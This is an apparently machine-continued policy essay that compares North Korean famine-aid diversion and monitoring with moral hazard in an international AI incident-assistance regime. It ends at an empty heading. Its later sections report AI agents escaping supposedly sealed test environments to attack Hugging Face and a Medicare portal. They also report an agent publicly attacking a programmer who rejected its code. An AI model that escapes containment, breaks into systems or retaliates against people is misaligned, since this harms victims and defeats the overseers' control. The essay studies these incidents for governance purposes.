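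Humanitarian aid first arrived in large amounts in 1996, yet North Korea received slightly less foreign grain that year than in 1993. Haggard and Noland find that commercial purchases fell as aid rose. By 1999 the government was buying less than 200,000 tonnes a year. They conclude that it used aid to replace its own purchases and spent the savings on other things. In 1999 it also bought 40 MiG-21 fighters and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan.

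North Korea's government may have bought less food in the mid-1990s because the economy was collapsing and it had run short of foreign currency. Wonhyuk Lim, a South Korean researcher, notes that all imports fell in those years. Haggard and Noland reply that food purchases fell much further than total imports, and stayed flat when total imports recovered. A currency shortage can explain why the government bought little food in the worst years, but not easily why it still bought little once it could afford more of other things.

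The amount of imports that food aid replaced is less certain. Haggard and Noland calculate that if North Korea had kept importing food at its 1993 level and received the same aid, it could have met its people's normal demand. But China supplied two-thirds of the grain imported in 1993, probably much of it on easy terms, so that year's imports may overstate what North Korea could later afford at full price.

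Lim also suggests, in a passage that Feffer quotes, that planners cut purchases because they thought aid had made them unnecessary, not because they wanted people to starve. Lim thus defends their motives but largely concedes that aid replaced purchases. Haggard and Noland accept that donors would probably have given less if the government had kept buying. When donors fill a gap, each tonne that a government stops buying brings in another tonne of aid, and its people eat no better. North Koreans fared worse because donors never filled the whole gap.

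### Bargaining over access

WFP had to send its food through the state's distribution network. It opened an office in Pyongyang in November 1995, but at first its staff could visit only the west coast. In May 1997 a WFP official, Tun Myat, reportedly threatened to make no more appeals for North Korea unless he could see the north-east, one of the hungriest regions. The government let him in. In April 1998 WFP threatened to stop work in 50 counties it could not inspect. The government opened 11 of them, and WFP cut its planned aid by 55,000 tonnes, roughly what the other 39 would have received. Both threats came in the lean months before the harvest, when the government needed food most.

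By the end of 2000, WFP could visit about 167 of some 200 counties, but it had to request visits in advance. The government refused to admit Korean speakers or ethnic Koreans as WFP staff, and did not let resident staff take Korean lessons until 2004. Some aid workers, unable to read the signs, suspected that their guides had taken them to the same institution twice.

WFP had about 50 foreign staff at most, and some 43,000 institutions and distribution points received its food. At 300 visits a month, staff would need about 12 years to see every site once. One UN official said of these visits, "They don't mean anything, because there are no random visits." Staff partly got around this by giving notice of a visit to a county, then choosing on the day which of its orphanages to see.

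Médecins Sans Frontières and several other charities left because of such restrictions. Other organisations reported progress. The government refused 8% of WFP's requests for visits in 2002 and almost none by the end of 2004. Feffer cites a Canadian charity that judged monitoring in North Korea better than the average for its programmes. He also argues that donors scrutinised North Korea more closely than other countries in crisis.

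### The 30% estimate

Haggard and Noland estimate that officials, soldiers and others diverted perhaps 30% or more of the aid. Nobody measured this directly, so they combine several kinds of evidence:

- In 1997 a kilogram of rice cost 0.08 won on the ration and about 100 won in the market, so anyone who could move donated grain from one to the other stood to make a fortune.
- Aid workers privately estimated that their own programmes lost 10–30%.
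- Good Friends, a South Korean charity, reported that the army received 30% of aid, and government offices and state firms another 20%.
- Secretly filmed videos showed traders selling grain in sacks with donors' markings, some of them unopened.
- In a survey of refugees, only 7% of those who knew about the aid said they had received any, though some may have eaten donated food without knowing it.

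They then test whether diversion on this scale fits what they know of the food economy. From estimates of the harvest, the farmers' share, state rations and aid, they calculate how much food people must have bought in markets. Markets would have supplied 42% of what people ate if officials and others diverted 10% of aid, and 52% if they diverted 50%. Both results are close to what surveys suggest, so the test cannot distinguish modest from massive diversion. The 30% figure therefore rests mainly on the aid workers' estimates and the Good Friends report.

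The Good Friends report is weak evidence of diversion. Feffer points out that it relied on a single eyewitness and counted Chinese aid. China attached no conditions, so soldiers who ate Chinese grain were not diverting it. Haggard and Noland acknowledge that they could not verify the report. Richard Ragan, WFP's director in North Korea, said that losses of 10% are common in food aid worldwide and that he was confident WFP's food had largely gone where it was meant to. A commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says that systematic, large-scale diversion "has never been fully proven", though it adds that food was scarce enough in the 1990s to make diversion worthwhile.

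That objection is strongest against the claim that army commanders seized whole shipments, which Haggard and Noland also doubt. The army could take what it wanted from the domestic harvest, and it preferred Korean rice to donated wheat and maize. Haggard and Noland think it more likely that local officials and hungry soldiers took smaller amounts. Estimates that 10–30% of the aid was lost are easier to defend than higher ones.

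Even perfect monitoring would have missed another way for aid to benefit the army. Feffer considers it plausible that the government let donated food reach the intended schools and hospitals, then gave soldiers the domestic grain that civilians there would otherwise have eaten. A government can also benefit without diverting any aid by importing less food and keeping the money it saves.

### Diverted grain and market prices

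Haggard and Noland argue that much of the grain diverted from aid to North Korea went to markets, where it added to supply and may have lowered prices for everyone who bought food there.

Who gains when an official sells food aid depends on whom the aid was meant for. Suppose an official sells 100 sacks intended for an orphanage. The children have no money to buy food, so the market has 100 more sacks and the price falls. Shoppers gain while the children go hungry. Now suppose the sacks were meant for families who would otherwise have bought 100 sacks. The official's sale adds 100 sacks to the market, but the families now have to buy 100, so the price hardly changes and the official gains at the families' expense.

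Diverting food aid to markets lowers prices most when the people who lose the aid are the least able to buy food. Cheaper grain also reduces farmers' income and their incentive to grow more. The market price of rice fell from 77 won a kilogram in 1998 to 47 in 2000, and Haggard and Noland think diversion probably contributed. The aid that reached its intended recipients and a modest recovery in farming would also have pushed prices down.

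### Donors that asked for less

Conditions on aid work only if the recipient cannot get food elsewhere without them. American aid declined after 1999, while South Korea gave more as part of a policy of improving relations with the North. Seoul placed few demands on how Pyongyang used the food, though it said it was improving monitoring as the two sides built trust. China's aid came with no effective monitoring.

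In early 2005 WFP seemed close to much better terms for monitoring its aid. The government agreed in principle to regular household surveys, ration cards for recipients, and checks on food from the port to local distribution centres. Then North Korea had its best harvest in a decade and South Korea increased its aid. *A Matter of Survival* (Human Rights Watch, 2006) reports that in September a deputy foreign minister asked the UN to end WFP's emergency aid by the end of the year. The next month the government again banned private trade in grain.

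UN officials responded by stressing how much North Korea still needed WFP. Haggard and Noland argue that this weakened their position, because it signalled to the government that WFP would not leave. In February 2006 WFP's board approved a programme for 1.9 million people, less than a third of its previous target. At the government's insistence, the plan allowed at most ten foreign staff, all based in Pyongyang, who could visit projects elsewhere only once a quarter.

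The good harvest might have led the government to demand this even without South Korean and Chinese food. A North Korean diplomat also blamed a new American law that linked humanitarian support to greater openness. But the government kept accepting South Korean and Chinese aid, which suggests that it objected to WFP's inspections more than to foreign food. Haggard and Noland therefore want donors to work through WFP. Doing so would have strengthened WFP's position in 2005, but only if South Korea and China had been willing to withhold food when Pyongyang refused inspections.

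### Food for talks

The main donors also had political aims. Haggard and Noland find that these aims usually led governments to maintain or increase aid in order to draw North Korea into negotiations. Noland describes American policy as "food for talks" because the United States repeatedly used food to encourage North Korea to discuss its nuclear weapons and missiles. Japan, by contrast, stopped its aid completely on several occasions. Political aims therefore sent food to an adversary instead of an ally, as Fink and Redaelli found that donors sometimes do after natural disasters. These aims probably also weakened monitoring, because a government that gives food to keep negotiations going has little reason to stop when inspectors cannot enter a county.

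By 2022 Noland thought aid was unlikely to win diplomatic concessions, because North Korea seemed committed to its nuclear weapons and the major powers were too divided to coordinate. That May, Russia and China had vetoed tighter UN sanctions after a North Korean missile test.

Relief agencies' access probably peaked around 2008. The government then restricted it as aid declined, and foreign staff lost access entirely when the government closed the border in January 2020 because of COVID-19. Noland's account dates from August 2022, so it does not show whether any have returned by 2026. Without foreign staff in the country, outsiders have to judge hunger from satellite images and from market prices that informants smuggle out, neither of which can show who receives donated grain.

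## Would promised help make AI developers and states less careful?

In North Korea, the government that let food run short also received the aid. But after an AI incident, the party that took the risk and the party that needs help may be in different countries. A company in one country might release an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight) that disables hospitals in another. Whether promised help would make developers and states less careful therefore depends on whose losses it would reduce.

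| Possible help | What it would involve | Who saves money |
|---|---|---|
| Containment team | Specialists isolate affected machines and cancel stolen passwords | The country struck, and the developer if it would otherwise have to pay |
| Defensive tools | Operators get software that finds security flaws | Operators of the systems under attack |
| Compute | Another country lends processing capacity while servers are offline | Whoever owns the failed servers |
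| Restored services | Engineers set up temporary payment, power or hospital systems | The public and the government of the country struck |
| Money for victims | A fund pays for injuries and lost income | Victims, and the developer if it would otherwise owe them |

Moral hazard is a concern when someone can count on receiving help after an attack. Help that arrives before an attack is a form of prevention and raises little concern. Developers have already provided this kind of help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and issued 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

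An AI developer chooses how thoroughly to test and isolate its agents, its home government chooses how strictly to supervise it, and every government chooses how well to protect its own hospitals and power grids. Foreign engineers who restore a struck country's hospitals save that country money, but they save the developer money only if it would otherwise have paid for the repairs.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available model from an American developer. The chatbot gives harmful advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. If an international fund compensated the patients, the local company might become less careful, but the developer would have little reason to change because it probably did not expect to pay anyway.

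### Why governments may be unable to refuse

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives two conditions under which charity hazard would affect AI developers. The possible harm must be large enough to force an emergency government response, and the government must consider the industry so important to the economy or national security that it would support the industry through the shock. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition until someone can rule out the disasters that experts warn of, such as a criminal using AI to make a biological weapon. He thinks AI is increasingly likely to meet the second, because US administrations of both parties have treated the industry as essential.

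Trout recommends compulsory insurance for leading developers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and so has an interest in that recommendation. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says that the company did not fund the research and that he finished it before he joined.

Trout argues that charity hazard can arise without a bailout. If the state contains an incident or supports the victims without charging the developer, it subsidizes the developer by paying costs the developer caused. Cheap loans or generous contracts to help the industry recover would also be subsidies. From a brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, he concludes that the companies received little charity but relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Even a company that later reimburses the government benefits,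 because it does not have to maintain its own emergency fleet.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) argues that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse either a bailout for a critical industry or relief for disaster victims. Donors face the same commitment problem after a flood. Unlike a bailout, however, relief need not reward carelessness, because the government can pay victims at once and then recover the money from the developer. Relief becomes a subsidy to the developer if the government never seeks repayment or the developer cannot pay.

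American experience with other extreme risks partly supports Trout. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. It charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack, so an insurer gains little by covering safer clients. Trout cites evidence that this created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes in other rich countries. He also says that the government phased out its indemnity for nuclear power operators over worries about charity hazard. But both schemes led private companies to take on more of the risk than they had been willing to bear alone, so a public promise can also increase private responsibility.

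Tran worries that compensation funds backed by states or international bodies could leave profits with private companies while the public bears the losses, and that governments might then compete to attract developers by loosening their rules. Tran finds the case for public money weaker for AI incidents than for a pandemic or a financial crisis, partly because AI is mostly a commercial product and partly because a slow response to an AI incident may do less harm. Tran makes an exception where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity, for example by deploying the system itself.

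The point about slow responses applies more to a faulty chatbot than to an agent that is breaking into computers. Tran also says that AI failures in critical infrastructure or military systems could demand an immediate international response. A fund would lead a home government to loosen its rules only if it replaced something that government would have paid. Most governments now pay nothing for harm that their developers cause abroad. If 50 countries shared the cost of a fund equally, the home government would pay 2% of such harm, which is more than most pay now but too little to make it strict.

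### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In late 2025, people argued publicly about whether the US government would rescue an AI company. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview from 17 October, OpenAI's chief executive discussed what happens when something becomes huge enough. PC Gamer quotes him as saying "the federal government is kind of the insurer of the last resort".

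On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further and suggested that the government provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centres, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). Within hours she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" in a post quoted by ITPro. Unnamed officials said in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) that the idea was not being considered.

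Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, was not reassured. In a letter of 18 November that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately becoming so entangled with the government and the economy that the government would have to step in. Her office said the White House had not replied by late January 2026.

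This dispute is weak evidence about whether promised help would make AI accidents more likely. Friar was talking about the cost of building data centres, and nobody proposed that the government pay for damage done by OpenAI's systems. A company that expects help with its debts may borrow too much without testing its models any less. The link to safety is indirect. Cheaper finance lets a developer build faster, and a government that has guaranteed the developer's loans would lose money if it shut the company down after an accident.

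Sacks supported his promise by saying that the United States has at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, similarly argues that no technology company is too big to fail. Their argument is strongest when one company makes a bad investment, and weaker if an accident forces a widely used model offline. Trout and colleagues note that three suppliers account for more than 80% of business deployments of the most capable models. Thousands of customers would therefore have to switch at the same time, possibly to models with the same fault.

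Sacks's promise, like a donor's announced limit on flood aid, may not hold after a disaster. The government could find it harder to refuse a rescue if it owned part of the company. In 2026 OpenAI held early discussions about giving the government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns that a government with shares in AI companies would have a direct reason to rescue them, and that the stake could shield OpenAI from regulation. For an incident abroad, this protection is probably the greater danger, since a home government that profits from a developer may be reluctant to help foreigners investigate it.

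### Large losses and small shares

The condition from the embankment example can show how much promised help would matter. Suppose that an AI incident would cost a country $300 million instead of $30 million, while the precaution still costs $4 million and cuts the chance from 30% to 10%. The precaution then reduces the expected loss by $60 million, so the country buys it unless help covers more than 93% of the loss.

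A developer's calculation may be very different. Suppose it would bear only 5% of the same loss. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Who decides | Loss it would bear | What the precaution saves it | Does it pay 4 for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, no help | 300 | 60 | Yes |
| Country, half the loss covered | 150 | 30 | Yes |
| Country, 95% of the loss covered | 15 | 3 | No |
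| Developer bearing 5%, no help | 15 | 3 | No |

The developer skips the precaution although nobody has promised it help. Like a country whose rescuers cover 95% of its losses, it bears only 5% of the harm, but its victims bear the rest. The 5% is invented, but a developer's share might be low for several reasons. Victims may be unable to prove which company in a long supply chain caused the harm, or to sue that company in a foreign court. The damage may also exceed what the developer owns and what insurers will cover. Trout puts the insurers' limit at about $20 billion at most.

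Help can still make developers less careful if the law makes them pay a larger share of the losses. A developer that bears 10% of the loss saves $6 million from the precaution and buys it. If free containment then cuts its bill by 40%, the saving falls to $3.6 million and the developer no longer buys the precaution. Moral hazard among developers would therefore become more serious as liability improved.

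Promised help discourages expensive precautions first, as it does with flood defences. If holding back a model for several months cost $50 million and reduced the risk by the same amount, the country would require the delay only if help covered less than about a sixth of the loss. The 93% figure is reassuring about backups and security patches, but much less so about delays and strict licensing, which may be what prevents the worst incidents.

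Competition raises the cost of care for a developer even if the precaution itself is cheap. If testing delays a product and sends $6 million worth of business to rivals, a $4 million precaution costs the developer $10 million, and the developer would have to bear a sixth of the total loss before the precaution was worth taking. Trout adds that founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. He does not compare the size of these effects with that of charity hazard. But competition probably weakens care more than charity hazard does, because it affects a developer every week, while a rescue is a distant possibility.

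As with floods, promised help should do less to make developers and states careless when more of the harm is irreparable. Trout notes that in a catastrophe threatening human survival, governments would be no more able to pay than the companies. Charity hazard should therefore be greatest for incidents serious enough to bring rescuers but limited enough for them to repair, such as a long banking failure. A developer's managers may personally care about deaths, but the company's accounts include only the harm it might have to pay for.

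### Punishment instead of rescue

A developer that causes a disaster may face new restrictions instead of receiving help. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash that hurt its profits and slowed its growth. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout accepts that anyone who expects such a backlash against AI should worry less about charity hazard, since the two are partly alternatives. But a government can both help an industry and restrict it. After 2008, the United States rescued its largest banks and then regulated them more tightly.

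There are signs that American politicians would respond to an AI disaster with controls. thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with advanced models that escape their safeguards. The bill gives little indication of what a government would do if the country's leading developer were responsible and its rivals were Chinese.

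Fear of a backlash also gives any one company only a weak incentive to be careful, because a backlash would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones. From 1975, American nuclear operators had to share the cost of a very large accident at any of their plants, yet they did not create an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. This is only one industry's history, but it suggests that a shared penalty may not make AI developers much more careful before the first disaster.

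The fear of punishment can also keep companies quiet. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Trout and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where a company worried about being sued may call in lawyers before engineers and hide what it learns. So a backlash can make developers more careful but also less willing to ask for help.

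### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In 2026, AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hugging Face case is the more useful test because its timeline is known. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, to agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

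The evidence for charity hazard here is thin. No international regime for AI emergency assistance existed, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to think that a government would clean up after a failed test. Foreign specialists also could not have contained the agents on their own. They could have helped Hugging Face close the holes in its systems, but they would have needed OpenAI to switch off its agents.

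The idea that developers bear too little of the loss fits better, since OpenAI was running the test and another company suffered the break-in. But OpenAI was harmed too. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, a significant loss for a company competing with rivals. In September, according to Axios, a US senator opened an investigation into the breach. If OpenAI could have foreseen these consequences, it had a reason to isolate its agents better.

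A mistake explains the failure at least as well as either incentive does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An engineer who wrongly believes a test environment is sealed will see no need for a second barrier, whether the company would have to pay for 5% of the damage or all of it. This supports Trout's point about overconfidence more than his point about rescue.

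In the Medicare portal case, the agents entered a public service, which raises the question of what a government would do. Australia has to protect its patients' records and keep the scheme working, whoever ran the agents. A promise of foreign help would hardly tempt it to neglect passwords and monitoring, which cost little compared with the harm a serious breach could do. A government in this position most needs to learn of the intrusion quickly, and the developer may be the only party able to recognise its own agents.

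In the Hugging Face case, that recognition came a week after the attack ended. The victim had already made the attack public, so the main problem seems to have been that OpenAI did not know. A promise of help can bring earlier warning only when someone knows about an incident and is deciding whether to report it.

### What earlier warning is worth

Suppose promised help does lead to earlier reports, and responders who arrive sooner can limit the damage. In the example with a $300 million loss, a careful country or developer spends $4 million on the precaution and still faces an expected loss of $30 million, for a total of $34 million. If earlier reports cut the damage from any incident by a fifth, the total falls to $28 million. But if the promise also leads the careful party to drop the precaution, the total rises to $72 million.

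Ignoring the cost of the help itself, the promise is therefore worth making if the chance that it eliminates the precaution is below about 14%. This threshold is higher when early warning prevents more damage.

| Damage avoided through earlier warning | Total if the precaution continues | Total if the precaution stops | Highest acceptable chance of losing the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 28 | 72 | 14% |
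| One half | 19 | 45 | 58% |
| Two thirds | 14 | 30 | Any |

A promise of help cannot make a developer drop a precaution it was already skipping. Without help, the expected loss is $90 million, and cutting the damage by a fifth saves $18 million. The promise therefore reduces care least where care was poorest to begin with. But if the promise becomes permanent, it could keep the developer's share of the loss too low for it ever to buy the precaution.

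Early warning probably matters more for AI agents than for floods, because agents can copy passwords and move to other systems while responders are still looking for them. But nobody has measured how much damage a day's notice would prevent, and evidence from other emergencies suggests that promising help may not get people to report them. The governments that Grossman studied usually did not ask for foreign aid, even after large floods and droughts. AI developers have further reasons to stay silent, including trade secrets, lawsuits and investors' reactions, and an offer of free help from engineers may not outweigh them.

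Promising help is much easier to justify for countries that might be struck than for developers. Those countries would still bear most of a large loss, so the promise should seldom weaken their cheaper precautions, and it gives their officials a reason to report suspicious activity before they know who caused it. Developers may already bear too small a share of the loss, and paying their bills would reduce that share further. An assistance regime could still send specialists to a developer immediately, because people in danger cannot wait for fault to be settled, and charge the developer afterwards. Collecting the money would depend on the developer's home government, which may have the most to lose from a large bill.

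## Safeguards for an international AI assistance regime

Governments have so far done more to warn one another about AI incidents than to help one another recover. The fullest proposal for assistance is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House. They want allied countries to form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The teams would diagnose a threat and help limit the damage, and countries with little expertise could use shared facilities for monitoring and forensics. The paper leaves the question of who pays to later negotiations.

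The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, mainly recommends reporting incidents, practising for them and sharing information across borders. It also recommends that international institutions help countries build their own capacity, which would be assistance before an emergency rather than during one. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The plan covers China's own emergencies and does not offer help to other countries.

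In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). They also planned a wider dialogue, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). In his description, which Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) takes from the official text, each side would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, but would not provide assistance through the channel. Later that month Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved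 in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Even a channel for warnings may fail. Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a midair collision in 2001. The governments may also have little to pass on. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents.

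### Containment for everyone, conditions on the rest

When donors stopped food aid to Ethiopia, displaced families suffered for the conduct of officials. An AI assistance regime could avoid this by offering urgent containment to any state that asks, however careless it has been. The case for this is stronger than it is for flood relief, because an AI agent that is still stealing passwords in one country can reach other countries. Less urgent help can wait for evidence and come with conditions.

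| Help | Evidence needed before it starts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and advice | The requesting state's own report | None |
| Containment team | Signs that the incident is still spreading | Access to the affected systems |
| Restricted defensive tools | Confirmation by outside specialists | Use for a limited time, under supervision |
| Money for recovery | An independent count of the losses | A larger share for states that have prequalified |

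Offering money would bring back the commitment problem, because donors would want to help an unqualified state whose hospitals had been closed for weeks, even if the rules forbade it. A rule that gave such states nothing would probably fail, as the IMF's debt rule did in the case of Greece. Guaranteeing them a smaller share would be easier to defend.

Prequalification, which the IMF uses for its Flexible Credit Line, would reward states for preparing before an incident. To qualify, a state might have to keep a contact point open day and night, require its developers to report incidents and preserve logs, and prove that those developers can shut down their agents. Regular drills should count for more than documents, since The Future Society found that many organisations have response plans they have never tested.

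A strict standard would exclude countries that cannot afford to meet it, unless other members paid for their preparations. It might also exclude the United States, which has no federal reporting duty. Members would then be tempted to lower the standard, because a regime without the United States would lack much of the expertise it needs.

### Billing the developer

The nuclear Assistance Convention lets helpers charge the requesting state. An AI regime could instead pay for containment immediately and bill the responsible developer later, which would raise the developer's share of the loss.

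A large bill also gives the developer a reason to hide. Suppose it would owe $20 million and sees a 50% chance that investigators will identify it if it stays silent. Silence costs it $10 million on average. A discount of a quarter for prompt reporting would cut the bill to $15 million, which is still more than $10 million. If the regime also doubled the bill for concealment, silence would cost $20 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper. In general, a developer that considers only the bill reports when

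(1 − discount) × normal bill ≤ chance of identification × bill after concealment.

On these terms, reporting pays if the chance of identification is at least 37.5%. In practice the chance would have to be higher, because a report can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers. A discount also would not help when the developer does not know what its agents have done, as seems to have happened at OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack.

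The institute that sends the response team should not prepare the bill. The Future Society explains that AI safety institutes get early access to models through voluntary relationships with developers, and that enforcement powers would undermine those relationships. A separate panel could decide who was responsible.

Collecting payment from developers would be the hardest part, since a developer's home government may refuse to enforce a foreign panel's decision. Member governments could guarantee their own developers' bills in advance, up to a limit. That liability would give them a reason to supervise developers more strictly, but it might also deter them from signing.

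### Deciding when help begins

When triggers are published, governments know when they can expect help, and unexplained favours are easier to spot, as they were with the American damage indicator. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for judging whether an incident needs an international response, and these could serve as a starting point. In the paper, to "escalate" is to mobilise other countries, while an "alert" provides information or support for a country's capacity.

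| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue, because the framework excludes no field |
| 3. Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model, or has its developer lost control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
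| 5. Has harm reached level 4 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Does its spread across borders require international action? | If so, escalate; some lesser cases bring an alert |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Was there a serious near miss that could recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

The third criterion can be met before harm is confirmed. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in such cases there is little time to act and nobody can see the whole path from cause to damage. California's law on advanced AI, by contrast, counts the theft of a model as a reportable incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the developer may never learn whether it did.

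Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, including an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's programming tool, and two operations linked to Russian military intelligence. Two led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens, and in the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a school shooting, before which OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about the attacker's chats, and Israel's use of AI to select military targets.

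The results depend a good deal on judgement. The framework excludes no field, yet the researchers discarded the Israeli case, which would have been the most severe of the ten, because it was military. They also give conflicting reasons why the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok escalated. In one passage they judge the combined harm severe enough, but in another they judge it insufficient and rely only on the spread across borders. If one team can reach both answers, governments with money at stake will disagree too.

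These criteria suit decisions about warnings better than those about money. When harm may be irreversible, Gomez and colleagues begin with the worst plausible estimate. This is sensible for containment but would reward exaggeration if payments depended on the estimate. They also combine related incidents that occur within 30 to 90 days of one another, depending on the shared cause. A government could use this to push several small incidents over a threshold, as an American state can by treating two storms as one disaster. The sixth criterion includes whether the affected state can cope alone, which matters most for assistance, but the written rule does not specify how this changes the result.

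### False alarms and the developer's evidence

Inspectors can count the houses ruined by a flood, but the best evidence of an AI incident is often in a developer's logs. Gomez and colleagues found that data were missing in nearly every case they tested. Most often, developers held the missing data and were unlikely to share it unless the law required it. Sometimes a different company has the evidence, as with the exposed database. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it.

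The victim of an attack may be unable to prove whose agents caused it, or even that any agents did. In the Hugging Face case, a strict requirement for proof would have delayed help for the four days between the company's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible.

A loose standard would invite false alarms. A government that wanted a tool for finding security flaws, which is useful for attack as well as defence, could falsely claim that a foreign company's AI agents had entered its power grid. It could also demand the company's logs to learn how a rival's systems work, and a developer might accuse a competitor for the same reason. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because no such regime exists yet. Many mistaken requests would be honest, since an ordinary cyberattack can look like the work of an AI agent.

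Independent specialists could examine the logs on the developer's premises to determine whether the agents belonged to that developer, whether they are still running, and which systems they reached. The requesting state would receive the specialists' answers but not the logs. If the specialists found that the state had knowingly made a false claim, it could lose access to tools and money for several years, but not to warnings or containment.

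The outside committee that rejected a famine classification in Yemen in 2018 is a good precedent for such a review, but like that committee, AI investigators would depend on the data they could see. Even if reading logs were much faster than recounting Uganda's refugees, a full check would still have to wait until after containment. A developer could defeat the arrangement by refusing to open its logs, unless its home government had agreed to compel it to do so.

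### Few helpers and political steering

A pooled fund could divide money by a published formula, much as UN officials allocate grants from the Central Emergency Response Fund. Skilled people and restricted models are harder to pool, because few companies and governments have them. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to figures that Lee and Hedlin cite. Even the US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute. An assistance regime would therefore have to borrow experts from companies, some of which compete with the developer under investigation.

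Wilkinson and colleagues favour teams of allies because allies already trust one another and share intelligence. These teams would start work sooner, but political alliances would also influence what help each country gets. An ally could call on a team immediately, while a country outside the group might have to rely on a shared facility.

Governments already restrict access to AI technology for strategic reasons. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips while licensing some sales, as VOA notes. If a Chinese hospital network needed emergency computing capacity, an American supplier might need government permission to provide it, and officials would make that decision amid the same rivalry that led to the restrictions.

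Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to infrastructure operators is a partial test of how suppliers share defensive models. Karson and Koh report that the model worried Chinese specialists too, and that its release seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk. But giving operators access shows little about how a supplier would choose between governments. A list of recipients would not show this either, because a company has good reason to start with the makers of the most widely used software, wherever they are.

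Researchers could detect steering only if they knew which governments asked for access, how exposed their systems were, and how long each waited for an answer. An assistance regime could publish this information after a delay. It could also ask suppliers to pledge specialists and access to tools in advance, and let a duty officer assign them according to the published triggers. A supplier could still break its pledge when a rival asked for help, but the refusal would be on record.

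### Protecting helpers and secrets

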